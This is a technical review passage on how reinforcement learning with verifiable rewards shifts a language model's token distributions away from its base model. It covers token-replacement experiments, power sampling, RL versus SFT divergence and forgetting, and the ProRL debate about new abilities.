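Wang and colleagues trace the effect of "Okay" to the data Olmo saw before RL. Late in pretraining, the model was trained on synthetic reasoning texts, 83% of which began with "Okay". To test whether such an association could make a word effective, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of this data and trained the model again. Supplying a paragraph break and "Chicken" then gave 37.2% on MATH-500, while the same opening gave 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited data. A paragraph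 break and "Okay" still gave 38.3% with the edited data, even though that data no longer contained the word, perhaps because the model had learned the association earlier.

The experiment makes it hard to treat a change in the opening as evidence of new reasoning ability, because RL can make the model start in a way that its earlier training already linked to careful solutions. The experiment also shows that a "base model" may have seen a lot of text written in the style of a reasoning model, so results from such a model may not apply to one that has seen little or none.

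The method failed on Llama-3.1-8B. Under the "Answer:" template, 94% of the model's responses contained no answer that the checker could find, and none of the tested openings raised its accuracy above about 2%. With four worked examples in the prompt, its accuracy was 18.7%, and every tested opening lowered it. The researchers tested only a few openings, so an effective one may still exist. But Liu and colleagues found that RL also barely improved a smaller Llama model until they had trained it further on mathematical text. Both methods may depend on something that was mostly missing from these Llama models' earlier training data.

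Openings also make little difference for a model that already begins well. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 63.3% under the "Answer:" template. The best opening tested raised this score to only 66.1%, while "Okay" after a paragraph break lowered it to 60.0%. The choice of template matters far more than the first two tokens in this case, since Liu and colleagues measured 0.0% for the same model and benchmark under the R1 template.

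### Differences after the opening

Disagreement peaks at the first two tokens, but it also declines much more slowly over the rest of the response. In the mixed responses that Zhang and colleagues studied, the disagreement rate was highest in the first tenth, at 6.0%. Two disagreements at the very start would add only 0.3 percentage points to that rate, since responses averaged 6,217 tokens and a tenth of that is about 620. The rate was still 5.1% in the second tenth, and half of all disagreements came after the first 40% of the response.

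Zhang and colleagues read the base model's responses to 1,324 MATH problems and found two recurring kinds of context where the RL model strongly disfavored what the base model had written. One was stock openings such as "Let's solve the problem step by step", and the other was premature conclusions, such as announcing the roots of an equation before deriving them. They treat these observations as qualitative.

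A token's effect still depends on its position. Wang and colleagues inserted "Okay" at the start of different paragraphs in Olmo-3-7B's responses. Accuracy rose from 38% to about 70% when the word opened the first or second paragraph, but fell to between 23% and 30% when it opened any of the third to sixth. Evidently, a word that leads to careful reasoning at the start can disrupt a solution already under way, so a later token's effect depends on what the response already contains. On AIME problems, the RL model's choices after "Alright" added another 5.2 percentage points to accuracy, more than the opening had added.

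## Replacing tokens to test whether the measured differences matter

The measures so far describe how two models differ, but not which differences make the RL model more accurate. A single changed word might decide whether a solution succeeds, even if a much larger divergence elsewhere affects only the layout of the answer. Token replacement tests this by generating responses with most tokens from one model and a selected few from the other, then checking how often the answers are right.

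### How token replacement works

To insert the RL model's choices into the base model's text, a program repeats four steps until the response ends:

1. Both models read the same prefix and compute their next-token distributions.
2. A rule decides whether to intervene at this position, for example because the JS divergence exceeds 0.1.
3. If the rule applies, the program takes the next token from the RL model. Otherwise, it takes one from the base model.
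4. The program adds the token to the prefix that both models read next.

Swapping the models' roles gives the reverse experiment, which inserts the base model's choices into the RL model's text. Four studies use versions of this procedure:

| Study | Where the RL model's token goes in | RL token used | Base token used elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sparse but Critical* | JS divergence above a threshold | Sampled | Sampled |
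| *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* | Signed difference, KL divergence or entropy past a threshold | Sampled | Sampled |
| Akgül and colleagues | Top tokens differ | Top token | Top token |
| Zhang and colleagues | Top tokens differ | Top token | Sampled |

A replaced token stays in the prefix, so it affects everything written after it. Zhang and colleagues give an example from AIME 2025, where the task is to count the pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 that satisfy an equation. The solutions form two families, one with 51 pairs and the other with 67. All 16 of the base model's responses were wrong. None included a check for whether the families overlap, and two gave 118, the sum of the two counts.

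In one of the mixed responses, the text had just reached the same total of 118. The base model's top token would have started a new section, but the RL model's was "Wait". The response then checked whether any pair belonged to both families, found that (0, 0) did, and gave the correct answer, 117. The base model wrote most of this check, and the RL model chose only 84 of the response's 2,085 tokens.

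The same kind of replacement can also fail. In a problem about a rhombus, the mixed response relied on the assumption that the diagonals lie on the coordinate axes. The RL model then replaced "So" with "Wait", and a valid objection to the assumption followed. But the rest of the response still used the assumption and reached a wrong answer.

### Replacement in both directions

*Sparse but Critical* reports the experiment in both directions on Qwen2.5-32B and its two RL versions. In each run, the program made a limited number of swaps, then let the main model finish the response alone. The table gives the number of swaps needed to bring accuracy close to the other model's level, excluding swaps that left the token unchanged.

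| Benchmark and RL model | Tokens inserted | Share of tokens | Tokens per response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | RL into base | 3.86% | 38 | 8.2% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Base into RL | 5% | 29 | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | RL into base | 7.8% | 280 | 8.2% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | Base into RL | 10.1% | 173 | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
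| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | RL into base | 1.53% | 13 | 5.3% | over 14% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Base into RL | 4.73% | 31 | 12.7% | under 4% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | RL into base | 6.47% | 230 | about 5% | over 33% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | Base into RL | 9.89% | 181 | 32% | under 4.5% |

Erasing DAPO's gain on AIME 2024 required replacing a larger share of tokens than producing it did, but fewer tokens, because the responses were shorter. Dividing the number of replaced tokens by their share of the response gives lengths of roughly 3,600 tokens when RL tokens were inserted into base text and 1,700 when base tokens were inserted into RL text.

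Accuracy changed gradually with the number of swaps, and even the first few had a measurable effect, so the gains don't seem to depend on one token per response. Most of the base model's inserted tokens were plausible in context, so obvious errors did not cause the loss of accuracy.

On AIME 2025, inserting SimpleRL's tokens raised accuracy to over 14%, slightly above the RL model's 12.7%. The paper suggests that the mixture may avoid some of the RL model's failures. A gap this small on 30 problems could also be due to chance, especially because the 14% figure was picked from a curve.

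### Results that the procedure guarantees

The design of some replacement experiments guarantees their result. Akgül and colleagues decoded greedily and inserted the RL model's top token wherever the two models disagreed. This procedure reproduces the RL model's own greedy output, so the mixed responses had to match its accuracy on MATH-500, and they did for all four pairs of models. Akgül and colleagues conclude that a tiny set of token choices accounts for the RL model's whole advantage.

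But the mixed response should be the same as the RL model's own greedy response. At the first position, the program keeps the base model's top token if it matches the RL model's and otherwise inserts the RL model's, so the response begins with the RL model's top token either way. Both models then read the same prefix at the second position, and the same reasoning applies there and at every later position.

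Exact recovery is therefore not independent evidence that the replaced tokens matter. The procedure would reproduce the greedy output of any model with the same vocabulary, including one trained by SFT. Small deviations are possible, for example if the program skipped the rare tokens outside the base model's top five. The experiment can, however, measure how often the models disagree along the RL model's greedy text. The paper reports the same disagreement rates for this text as for the base model's text, 1.0% to 4.1%, although the two texts are different.

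A threshold of zero has the same effect in the sampling experiments. The program then uses the RL model wherever the distributions differ, and either model gives the same result where they are identical, so the mixture samples from the same distribution as the RL model.

For a rule based on KL divergence, the appendix of *Sparse but Critical* proves a more general bound. If the program replaces every token at positions where KL(base, RL) exceeds $\varepsilon$, then

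$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}, \pi_{\mathrm{RL}}) \le \varepsilon \, \mathbb{E}[N_0],$$

where $N_0$ is the number of positions in a mixed response at which the program did not intervene. The bound is zero when $\varepsilon$ is zero. At practical thresholds it guarantees very little. With $\varepsilon = 0.03$ and 1,000 such positions, it allows 30 nats per response, and as an earlier example showed, 2.3 nats can be enough to raise accuracy from 10% to 100%. The accuracy figures in the table above are therefore real findings, because the mixture could have stayed well below the RL model.

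Under any selection rule, replacing no tokens leaves the base model's output unchanged, and replacing every token gives the RL model's output. The useful results are how quickly accuracy rises as more tokens are replaced and whether some other change would have raised it as much.

### Changing top tokens without changing confidence

Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem with greedy decoding. They used the same rule as Akgül and colleagues, but sampled from the base model at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95 where the top tokens agreed. The mixed model therefore adopts the RL model's top tokens but keeps the base model's confidence everywhere else.

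In the invented example, the mixed model always writes "Wait" at the 4 switching positions. At the 20 sharpening positions, it writes "Wait" about 11% of the time, while the RL model never does with these settings. Those 20 positions account for 12.2 of the 20 nats of KL(base, RL). If the mixed model is nearly as accurate as the RL model, a large part of the divergence may have little effect on accuracy.

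On the 120 AIME problems, the mixture's accuracy was 18.44%, compared with 10.00% for the base model and 19.32% for the RL model. The mixture recovered 90.5% of the RL model's gain over the base model (95% confidence interval 77.0% to 108.6%) while taking about 4% of its tokens from the RL model. The improvement was spread across many problems, with the mixture more accurate than the base model on 47 and less accurate on 4.

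Inserting a few hundred tokens also nearly doubled the average response length, bringing it close to the RL model's, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of better choices from that of longer solutions. Saying that the base model wrote 96% of the text is also somewhat misleading, because the RL model would have preferred the same token at all those positions.

### Sharpening the base model without RL

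Power sampling, by contrast, uses no RL model and favors responses to which the base model already assigns high probability. If RL mainly shifted probability toward these responses, power sampling should recover much of the gain from RL.

Zhang and colleagues tested it with $\alpha = 4$, so that a response twice as probable as another under the base model should appear 16 times as often. Nobody can sample from this distribution directly. The method instead builds a response in 16 blocks and makes 10 attempts to improve the sample after each one, accepting or rejecting each revision according to its probability. On MATH-500, the results were:

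| Base model | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | Token replacement | RL model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 71.10% | 73.45% | 85.25% | 84.37% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 75.98% | 78.53% | 87.74% | 89.26% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.15% | 49.65% | 57.50% | 59.27% |

Power sampling recovered 18% to 27% of the gain from RL, while token replacement recovered 87% to 107%. In eight attempts per problem with Qwen3-4B-Base, power sampling solved 400 of the 500 problems and ordinary sampling solved 408, so power sampling did not widen the range of problems solved. It mostly made the base model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

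On AIME problems, power sampling brought no consistent gain:

| Base model and benchmark | Greedy decoding | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | RL model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, AIME 2024 | 16.67% | 10.00% | 9.58% | 23.13% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, AIME 2025 | 13.33% | 9.58% | 13.75% | 22.92% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, AIME 2024 | 20.00% | 20.00% | 16.67% | 26.67% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, AIME 2025 | 23.33% | 20.83% | 20.42% | 26.25% |

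Repetition seems to be part of the problem. The share of AIME responses that ended in a loop rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. Loops are easy to predict, so a method that favors probable text may favor them too.

These results are weaker than those of Karan and Du, who introduced power sampling for this purpose and reported MATH-500 accuracy close to GRPO's. The base models differ, and the share of the gain recovered also depends on how strong the RL model is. With only 10 attempts per block, the sampler may also not reach its target distribution. The test is therefore evidence against this sampler under an 8,192-token limit, and only indirect evidence against the idea that RL sharpens the base model.

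### Other positions and other tokens

A good control changes only one part of the replacement procedure. *Sparse but Critical* changed the positions, inserting DAPO's tokens at random places in the base model's text. Accuracy rose much more slowly than when the positions were chosen by divergence.

This is expected because the two models agree at most positions, so a swap at a random position usually changes nothing. In the invented example, 12 random positions out of 100 include at least one of the four switching positions only about 40% of the time, whereas choosing by divergence finds all four. The control confirms that the benefit comes from places where the models differ, but it doesn't show that the RL model's particular tokens matter there.

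Akgül and colleagues tested whether the choice of token matters. At the positions where the models disagreed, they inserted a random alternative from the base model's 20 most probable tokens. Accuracy was no better than the base model's and often worse. This rules out the possibility that any change at these positions would improve accuracy. However, the control is easy to beat because many of the 20 candidates may be poor continuations.

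The base model's own top token is a tougher alternative. Zhang and colleagues began every response with "Alright" and used the RL model only to find the disagreements, where they inserted the base model's top token:

| Condition on the 120 AIME problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| "Alright", then ordinary sampling | 13.23% |
| "Alright", then the base model's top token at disagreements | 14.74% |
| "Alright", then the RL model's top token at disagreements | 18.44% |

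Not sampling at these positions added 1.5 percentage points, which is within the variation between runs of the base model. Using the RL model's token instead added another 3.7 points, so most of the later benefit came from the RL model's choices.

Another useful test would insert the base model's second choice at the same positions. In the models that Akgül and colleagues studied, this would match the RL model's token in at least 61% to 86% of cases. If it recovered most of the gain, then knowing exactly where the base model's first choice was wrong would help nearly as much as knowing which token to write instead.

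In another control, they chose positions by the base model's entropy. Wherever entropy exceeded 1.2, they inserted the RL model's top token, whether or not the models disagreed. This affected 1.2% to 8.3% of tokens. The control matched the RL model's accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, came close for the same model with PPO, and produced substantial gains for the other two pairs.

Unlike the exact recovery, this result is informative, because the base model kept its own token wherever the two models disagreed but the base model's entropy was low. For the 7-billion-parameter GRPO model, matching RL on MATH-500 evidently did not require changing these confident predictions. The RL model still has to supply the replacement tokens, so the result shows that the base model's entropy helps determine where to replace tokens, but not which tokens to use.

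### Inserting "Wait" by rule

Since the RL model often writes "Wait" before checking its work, one might hope to get the same benefit by adding the word automatically. Zhang and colleagues counted 0.30 uses of "Wait" per response for the base model and 5.74 for the mixture. They then tried several rules that did not consult the RL model during generation:

| Rule applied to the base model | AIME accuracy |
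|---|---|
| None | 10.00% |
| Force "Wait" in place of a section header after a formula | 4.48% |
| Force "Re", as in "Re-examining", at similar places | 4.32% |
| Force both | 2.29% |
| Make "Re" more likely without forcing it | about 8.5% |
| Force "Wait" whenever it is among the top five tokens | 6.25% |

Every rule that forced a word lowered accuracy substantially. The paper's explanation is that a fixed rule interrupts the solution whether or not anything needs checking. For example, a section header after a formula may just mark the next step of a sound argument.

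Under the top-five rule, all 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong. Hard problems may trigger the rule more often, so this count alone doesn't prove that the insertions caused the failures. But even on the 36 problems that the base model could solve, accuracy was 26.8% for responses without an insertion and 2.0% for responses with at least one.

The rules imitate only a small part of what the RL model does. Zhang and colleagues classified 9,099 replacements in 38 successful responses, all to problems the base model had failed 16 times. Opening and pause words and the prefix "Re" made up 2.6% of the replacements, and ordinary changes of wording made up 74.7%. The failure of the rules is good evidence that more frequent reflection is not enough, but it is little evidence about the rest of the replacements. Keeping only the RL model's own uses of "Wait" would measure how much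 they contribute when well timed.

### Which measure finds the useful positions

*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* compared three rules for deciding when to replace a token sampled from the base model with one sampled from the RL model. The first rule replaced the token when the signed log-probability difference was below a threshold. The second did so when the KL divergence was above a threshold, and the third when the base model's entropy was. The researchers varied the thresholds to compare the rules at equal replacement rates, and measured how many tokens each rule had to replace to match the RL model on AIME 2024.

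Replacing 5% to 30% of tokens, selected by any of the three measures, was enough to reach the RL model's accuracy, while random replacement improved accuracy much more slowly. Selecting by the signed difference required the fewest replacements, around 10%, followed by KL divergence and then entropy. This order held for all three pairs of models and for several variants of entropy and divergence.

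Choosing which tokens to replace by divergence works better than choosing them by entropy, which suggests that uncertainty alone is an imperfect guide to what RL changed. Many positions have high entropy under both models, and replacing a token there has little effect.

The signed difference has a simpler advantage because it depends on which token the base model has just written. If the base model chooses "Wait" at a switching position, the signed difference is positive and the program keeps the token. A divergence rule replaces it anyway, usually with another "Wait".

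In the invented example, a signed threshold of −2 selects about 9 tokens in 100, nearly all of which change. A JS threshold of 0.05 selects all 24 uncertain positions, but only about 9 of those swaps change the token, so the two rules change almost the same number of tokens. If the paper's replacement rates include swaps that leave the token unchanged, as its algorithm suggests, part of the signed difference's advantage comes from counting those swaps. *Sparse but Critical* avoids this problem by reporting both the total number of swaps and the number that change the token.

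### Sparse replacement and new ability

The mixed model can also solve problems that neither the base model nor the RL model solves in a given number of attempts. Zhang and colleagues sampled 512 responses per AIME problem from Qwen3-4B-Base and its RL version, and 256 from the mixture. They also tested a simpler combination, which used the RL model for a whole response 92% of the time and the base model otherwise. This gave the same average accuracy as token replacement.

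| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.26% | 31.02% | 61.64% |
| RL model | 19.77% | 39.41% | 61.40% |
| Token replacement | 18.98% | 41.69% | 67.50% |
| Mixture of whole responses | 19.00% | 38.78% | 61.45% |

At 256 attempts, token replacement scored 6.10 percentage points higher than the RL model (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 11.02) and 6.05 points higher than the mixture of whole responses (0.93 to 10.98). It also scored 5.86 points higher than the base model, but that interval includes zero (−0.33 to 10.71), so the difference could be due to chance. The order was the same with Qwen3-8B, where token replacement solved 72.50% of problems, the base model 68.33% and the RL model 66.82%.

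Token replacement may do better because it keeps more of the base model's variety. Across 16 responses to a problem, the base model produced an average of 15.6 different openings, the mixture 9.7 and the RL model 3.2. Zhang and colleagues caution that they have not shown this variety caused the difference in problems solved.

The comparison gives every model the same number of attempts but not the same amount of computation. Token replacement runs two models at every step, so the RL model could make about 512 attempts with the same computation. Going from 128 to 256 attempts raised the RL model's score by 4.3 points, and another increase of that size would remove most of its deficit. The base model's responses are also half as long, so it could make roughly a thousand attempts. Its score rose by 9.1 points with the last doubling, so it would quite likely overtake the mixture.

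Selecting the results also produces a few striking successes. Token replacement solved eight problems that the base and RL models had each failed 16 times, with 12 correct responses out of 128 (9.4%). In the larger run, its accuracy on those eight problems was 3.6%. Zhang and colleagues do not count these successes as evidence that the mixture can solve problems that the RL model cannot.

The pass@256 results also don't show that RL created reasoning paths that the base model lacked. The mixture is a third model with its own distribution, and the base model may solve a problem on a later attempt after missing it in 256. *Sparse but Critical* interprets the success of sparse replacement as a sign that the base model could already reach the better solutions. The overlap check gives this some support, since the base model carried out most of the check once "Wait" was in the text.

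But the number of replaced tokens could be just as small if RL had taught the model something new. Suppose RL taught a model a theorem that the base model never uses. Once the theorem's name and statement were in the text, the base model might be able to apply it, so the two models would differ at only a few tokens. Some of the actual replacements do supply this kind of content, and even a single digit can give the result of a calculation that the base model got wrong. In one geometry problem, the base model was about to write that a length was 0, but the RL model wrote 6, which fixed the position of a point for the rest of the solution.

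## How the distance compares across training methods, recipes and training length

Whether a KL divergence is small depends on the comparison. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, an RL model's divergence from its base model on MATH-500 was 0.084, presumably in nats per token. That is about a hundred times the numerical noise that Yu and colleagues measured between two programs running the same weights, but less than a quarter of the divergence of an SFT model trained on the same questions. Published claims about small shifts are mostly based on comparisons with SFT, other RL recipes, or earlier stages of the same training run.

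### RL and SFT on the same questions

The comparison with SFT used copies of Qwen3-14B-Base trained on 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy was trained by GRPO, with a reward for correct answers. Others were trained by SFT on solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, filtered to remove wrong answers. The SFT model in the table was trained on solutions that Qwen3-32B wrote with its "thinking" mode off. IFEval is a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as putting a title in double brackets.

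| Model | KL on MATH-500 | KL on IFEval | MATH-500 accuracy | IFEval accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 0 | 60.4% | 69.2% |
| RL | 0.084 | 0.019 | 87.8% | 70.0% |
| SFT | 0.372 | 0.283 | 77.2% | 41.4% |

The SFT model diverged about four times as much as the RL model on mathematics and 15 times as much on IFEval, which has little to do with the training problems. Its average rank shift was 10.6 places, compared with 0.98 for the RL model.

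The two models reached different accuracies, but this strengthens the result, because RL gained more on MATH-500 than SFT (27 points versus 17) while diverging less from the base model. The learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, is a more serious problem because it was 50 times as high in the SFT run as in the RL run. Both values are ordinary for their methods, but SFT might have moved the model less at a lower learning rate.

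The scored text also differed, at least for the ranks, which were computed on each trained model's own responses. For the KL figures, the paper gives neither the scored text nor the direction. Two printed examples, from the RL model and a second SFT model that imitated the teacher's long "thinking" responses, show how much response length can matter. On a short algebra problem, 15 tokens changed rank in the RL model's response and 390 in the SFT model's. The SFT response was only two or three times as long, so length doesn't explain most of that gap. On a request for a resignation email, the counts were 14 and 158, but the SFT model fell into a loop and wrote more than 3,000 repetitive tokens, while the RL model wrote roughly 300. If the count of 158 covers the whole response, about 4% to 5% of the tokens changed rank in both responses.

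*Sparse but Critical* found the same ordering with Qwen2.5-32B. Its SFT model was trained for five epochs on 42,000 responses from a dataset distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On AIME 2024, this model had more positions with a JS divergence above 0.1 than the DAPO model, and its divergence stayed high throughout the response. At those positions, more of its top tokens ranked outside the base model's top three, and more had very low base probability. *Sparse but Critical* takes this as evidence that sparse change is not a general feature of fine-tuning.

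Here too, each model appears to have been scored on its own responses. R1's long, self-questioning style is unusual for Qwen2.5-32B, so some of the divergence may reflect style alone. Scoring both trained models on the same responses would help separate the effect of the text from that of training.

The same paper also compared the models' parameters, which doesn't require choosing a text. It divided the total absolute change in the parameters by the sum of their absolute values before and after training. With the same amount of data and number of steps, the ratio for Qwen2.5-32B was 0.0014 after RL and 0.0035 after SFT. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the ratios were 0.0014 and 0.0094. A parameter can change a lot without much effect on the output, though, so these ratios support the token-level result only indirectly.

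### Whose text the model learns from

In both studies, the SFT models were trained to imitate another model's text, while the RL models learned from their own outputs. The comparisons therefore can't separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the text's source. SFT on a teacher's solutions raises the probability of every token in them, including phrasing unrelated to getting the answer right.

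In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a model with SFT on text from an RL model. The SFT model achieved the same trade-off as RL between accuracy on the new task and forgetting (the loss of accuracy on other tasks). *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also reports less forgetting when SFT uses responses produced by RL. The source of the training text therefore seems to explain much of the usual difference between SFT and RL.

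A short calculation shows why a model's own text keeps it close. Suppose the base model solves a problem with probability $p$, and let $\pi$ be any model that always solves it. For a correct response $y$, the base model's probability is $p$ times its probability among correct responses only, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{base}}) = \log\frac{1}{p} + \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(\cdot \mid \text{correct})\big).$$

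The first term is the same for every model that always succeeds. The second is zero only if the trained model writes the base model's correct solutions in their original proportions. A teacher that formats and phrases solutions differently from the base model makes the second term large.

Shenfeld and colleagues argue that RL tends toward the solutions with the smallest KL divergence from the base model. RL does tend to move the model less than ordinary SFT, but actual RL runs can end up far from the minimum. When the base model solves a problem 60% of the time, the minimum divergence needed to solve it every time is about 0.5 nats for the whole response. If the figure of 0.084 nats per token is KL(RL, base) on the RL model's own text, a response passes 0.5 nats after about six tokens. Shenfeld and colleagues also constructed training data with the smallest possible divergence for one task,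 and SFT on those data could do better than RL.

### KL divergence and forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues report that a model's KL divergence from its base model, measured on the new task, predicts how much it forgets. On a small synthetic task using images of handwritten digits, RL and SFT models fell on the same curve relating forgetting to divergence. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an $R^2$ of 0.96 for the relationship, meaning that divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting.

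The relationship between divergence and forgetting was much weaker in *Retaining by Doing*, which estimated KL(base, trained) from 100 examples per evaluation set. Across its models, methods and datasets, the correlation was 0.52, so a straight line would account for only about 27% of the variation. RL still produced smaller divergences and less forgetting than SFT.

One reason is that a small shift can remove the method that another task needs. Suppose the base model uses method A on a task 90% of the time and method B 10% of the time, and only B works. If training on other problems reduces B to 0.1%, the model loses nearly all its ability on the task. Yet KL(trained, base) for the choice of method is only 0.10 nats, and KL(base, trained) is 0.37. A divergence measured on the training problems might not reflect the change.

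Cheng and colleagues explain forgetting in a similar way. In their theoretical model, RL keeps the strategies that received the most support from related training problems and preserves the base model's relative preferences among them. If none of those strategies works on a new task, the trained model fails at it, even though it has stayed as close to the base model as the training problems allowed. SFT keeps only the strategies the teacher demonstrated, so it is more likely to lose one that another task needs.

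Their experiments support the idea that distance is only part of the explanation. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, an instruction-tuned model from Google, with RL on the same mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. SFT usually caused more forgetting than RL, yet on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the Qwen SFT model did better than the RL models.

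A measurement on one kind of text can be a poor guide to how a model has changed on another. Most token distributions in the DAPO version of Qwen2.5-32B barely change on AIME problems, but *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* reports that its IFEval accuracy was 59.8%, against 83.8% for the base model.

Zhai and colleagues compared RL and SFT on search agents, using the same 200 training questions for both. The SFT model was trained to imitate expert solutions built from the dataset's annotations. For each test question that needed two searches in sequence, the starting model produced an average of 40.1 different sequences of search queries in 64 attempts, the RL model 45.5 and the SFT model 14.7. Of the SFT model's sequences, 97.7% never appeared in the starting model's attempts, compared with 83.9% for RL. The 83.9% is hard to interpret without a second set of attempts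 from the starting model, because that model varies its searches so much that it would rarely repeat a sequence exactly.

With 64 attempts at each of the 100 test questions, the RL model solved nine that the SFT model did not, and the SFT model solved one that the RL model did not. If neither model had an advantage, a split this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. Zhai and colleagues attribute the difference to the learning signal because both models trained on the same questions. But the models trained on different solutions, so an SFT model trained on the starting model's own successful attempts would be a better control.

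### Looser and tighter RL recipes

The distance also varies between RL recipes. In *Sparse but Critical*, the DAPO model diverged from its base model at many more token positions than the SimpleRL model did, and it gained far more accuracy. The two models were trained on different data and under different constraints, so the comparison doesn't show which part of the recipe caused the larger shift.

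The paper's two DAPO runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B isolate the effect of the upper clipping limit. The run with the 28% limit changed more positions, while the run with the 20% limit had larger changes at its most divergent positions and a higher average divergence at the start of the response.

A tighter limit can produce larger changes, probably in this case because the model from the 20% run became much more confident. Suppose the base model splits its probability 60 to 40 between two tokens. If RL reverses the split to 40 to 60, the JS divergence is only 0.02 nats. If RL gives the second token 98%, the divergence is 0.23 nats. The top token changes in both cases, but greater confidence makes the second divergence more than ten times as large.

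Removing the KL penalty doesn't necessarily produce a large shift, because the penalty only resists changes that the reward causes, and at many positions the reward causes hardly any. In the earlier example of eight responses with two correct, the two correct ones have a combined weight of about +3.5 and the six wrong ones about −3.5. If all eight put the same token after the same prefix, these weights cancel in DAPO, which weights every token in the group equally. Once the responses diverge, their prefixes differ, but the direct update to a nearly certain token is still small.

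The RL run with a divergence of 0.084 on MATH-500 and 0.019 on IFEval also had no KL penalty, but it lasted only 140 steps. Without a penalty, nothing prevents small changes from accumulating over a longer run.

*Sparse but Critical* also tested whether training improves when it concentrates on the tokens that are changing most. The researchers added a weight to each token in DAPO, based on an estimate of how much its distribution had changed since the previous update. One version gave tokens that had changed a lot up to 15% more weight, and the other gave them up to 15% less, so that stable tokens counted relatively more.

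| Weighting | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.61% | 18.75% | 75.08% | 42.48% |
| Favoring stable tokens | 35.90% | 19.90% | 78.97% | 44.92% |
| Favoring changing tokens | 36.74% | 20.00% | 78.40% | 45.05% |

Opposite weightings helped almost equally, so the experiment gives little reason to think that the tokens with the largest changes are the best ones to train on. The paper nevertheless treats the gains as evidence that a small set of tokens drives the improvement. The results are averages of three runs, and the gain of about 2.5 points is less than twice the reported spread of the unweighted runs.

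### How the distance grows during training

In the checkpoint analysis described earlier, the 95th and 99th percentiles of JS divergence grew faster than the lower percentiles. The overlap between the highly divergent positions at each checkpoint and those at the final one, checkpoint 200, rose gradually and then sharply near the end. Overlap is the number of positions in both sets divided by the number in at least one, so identical sets have an overlap of 1.

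Some of the final rise is unavoidable, because the last checkpoint overlaps perfectly with itself. But the low overlap until late in training means that many positions had only recently risen above the threshold or dropped below it. The set of changed positions was probably still shifting when training stopped, so a longer run could have changed more positions.

Because the analysis scores only the final model's responses, it would also miss any large changes that an earlier checkpoint showed in contexts the final model no longer reaches.

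The paper's longer run trained Qwen3-8B with DAPO for nearly twice as many steps as Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Divergence on AIME problems was still usually near zero, so training for longer does not necessarily end the sparsity. But Qwen3-8B is a different base model and may have needed less change. Measuring the effect of length would require divergences from the same run at both step counts.

### ProRL and the argument about new abilities

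The 2025 ProRL run was much longer than most RLVR runs. Its developers report tasks on which the starting model failed in every sampled attempt and the RL model succeeded every time. They conclude that RL can find solution paths entirely absent from the starting model when it has enough training time and unfamiliar enough tasks. Yue and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from other RL models, because the base model could also solve nearly all of the problems those models solved if it had enough attempts.

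Yue and colleagues compared models on benchmarks where the base models already solved many problems, which left few for RL to add. ProRL's most striking gains came from tasks where its starting model did very badly. Cheng and colleagues found that the same 200-step run on mathematics problems often lowered coverage within 1,024 attempts on mathematics benchmarks but raised it on BoxNet, where the base model rarely succeeded. Such gains therefore do not require an unusually long run.

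The training data can also determine whether coverage rises or falls. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 coding problems to the mathematics data, coverage on CodeContests, a programming benchmark, moved in the opposite direction from the run on mathematics alone.

As in other studies, a gain from zero observed successes does not show that the ability is new, because the base model may succeed too rarely for the sample to include a success. Making such a rare solution reliable is still a substantial improvement, since a solution that appears once in millions of attempts is of little practical use.

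KL divergence can't settle the dispute either, because changes in wording alone can make it large and a big rise in the success rate can add only a few nats per response.

ProRL's training logs would need care as a measure of distance, because the run periodically replaced the reference model in its KL penalty, as the iterative version of GRPO does. The penalty's divergence restarts from zero each time. Adding up the stages does not give the total, which can only be measured by comparing the final model directly with the starting model. For example, suppose a token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.03 before a reset and from 0.03 to 0.5 afterward. Counting all other tokens as one alternative, the divergences of the two stages are 0.07 and 1.08 nats, which add up to 1.15, but the divergence of the final distribution from the original one is 2.76 nats.

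### Models whose base weights are unpublished

The token-level measurements above come from open models with at most 32 billion parameters. Outsiders cannot compute any of the four measures for a closed model whose developer has not published the base weights, because each measure requires the base model's predictions. Even the trained model's complete next-token distributions would show only how confident that model is.

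An open base model can't stand in for a closed model's own base. Scoring a closed model's responses with Qwen2.5-32B would mix the effect of RL with every difference between the two developers' pretraining data, model designs and earlier fine-tuning. A response could have high perplexity under Qwen even if the closed model's own base assigns it high probability.

The same limitation applies to strange wording in a heavily trained model's reasoning, which could come from RL, SFT or the pretraining data. A researcher with access to the weights could compute an odd phrase's probability under the base model and each later checkpoint to find the stage at which it became likely. An average over the whole response would not reveal this, because a few unlikely tokens barely affect it.
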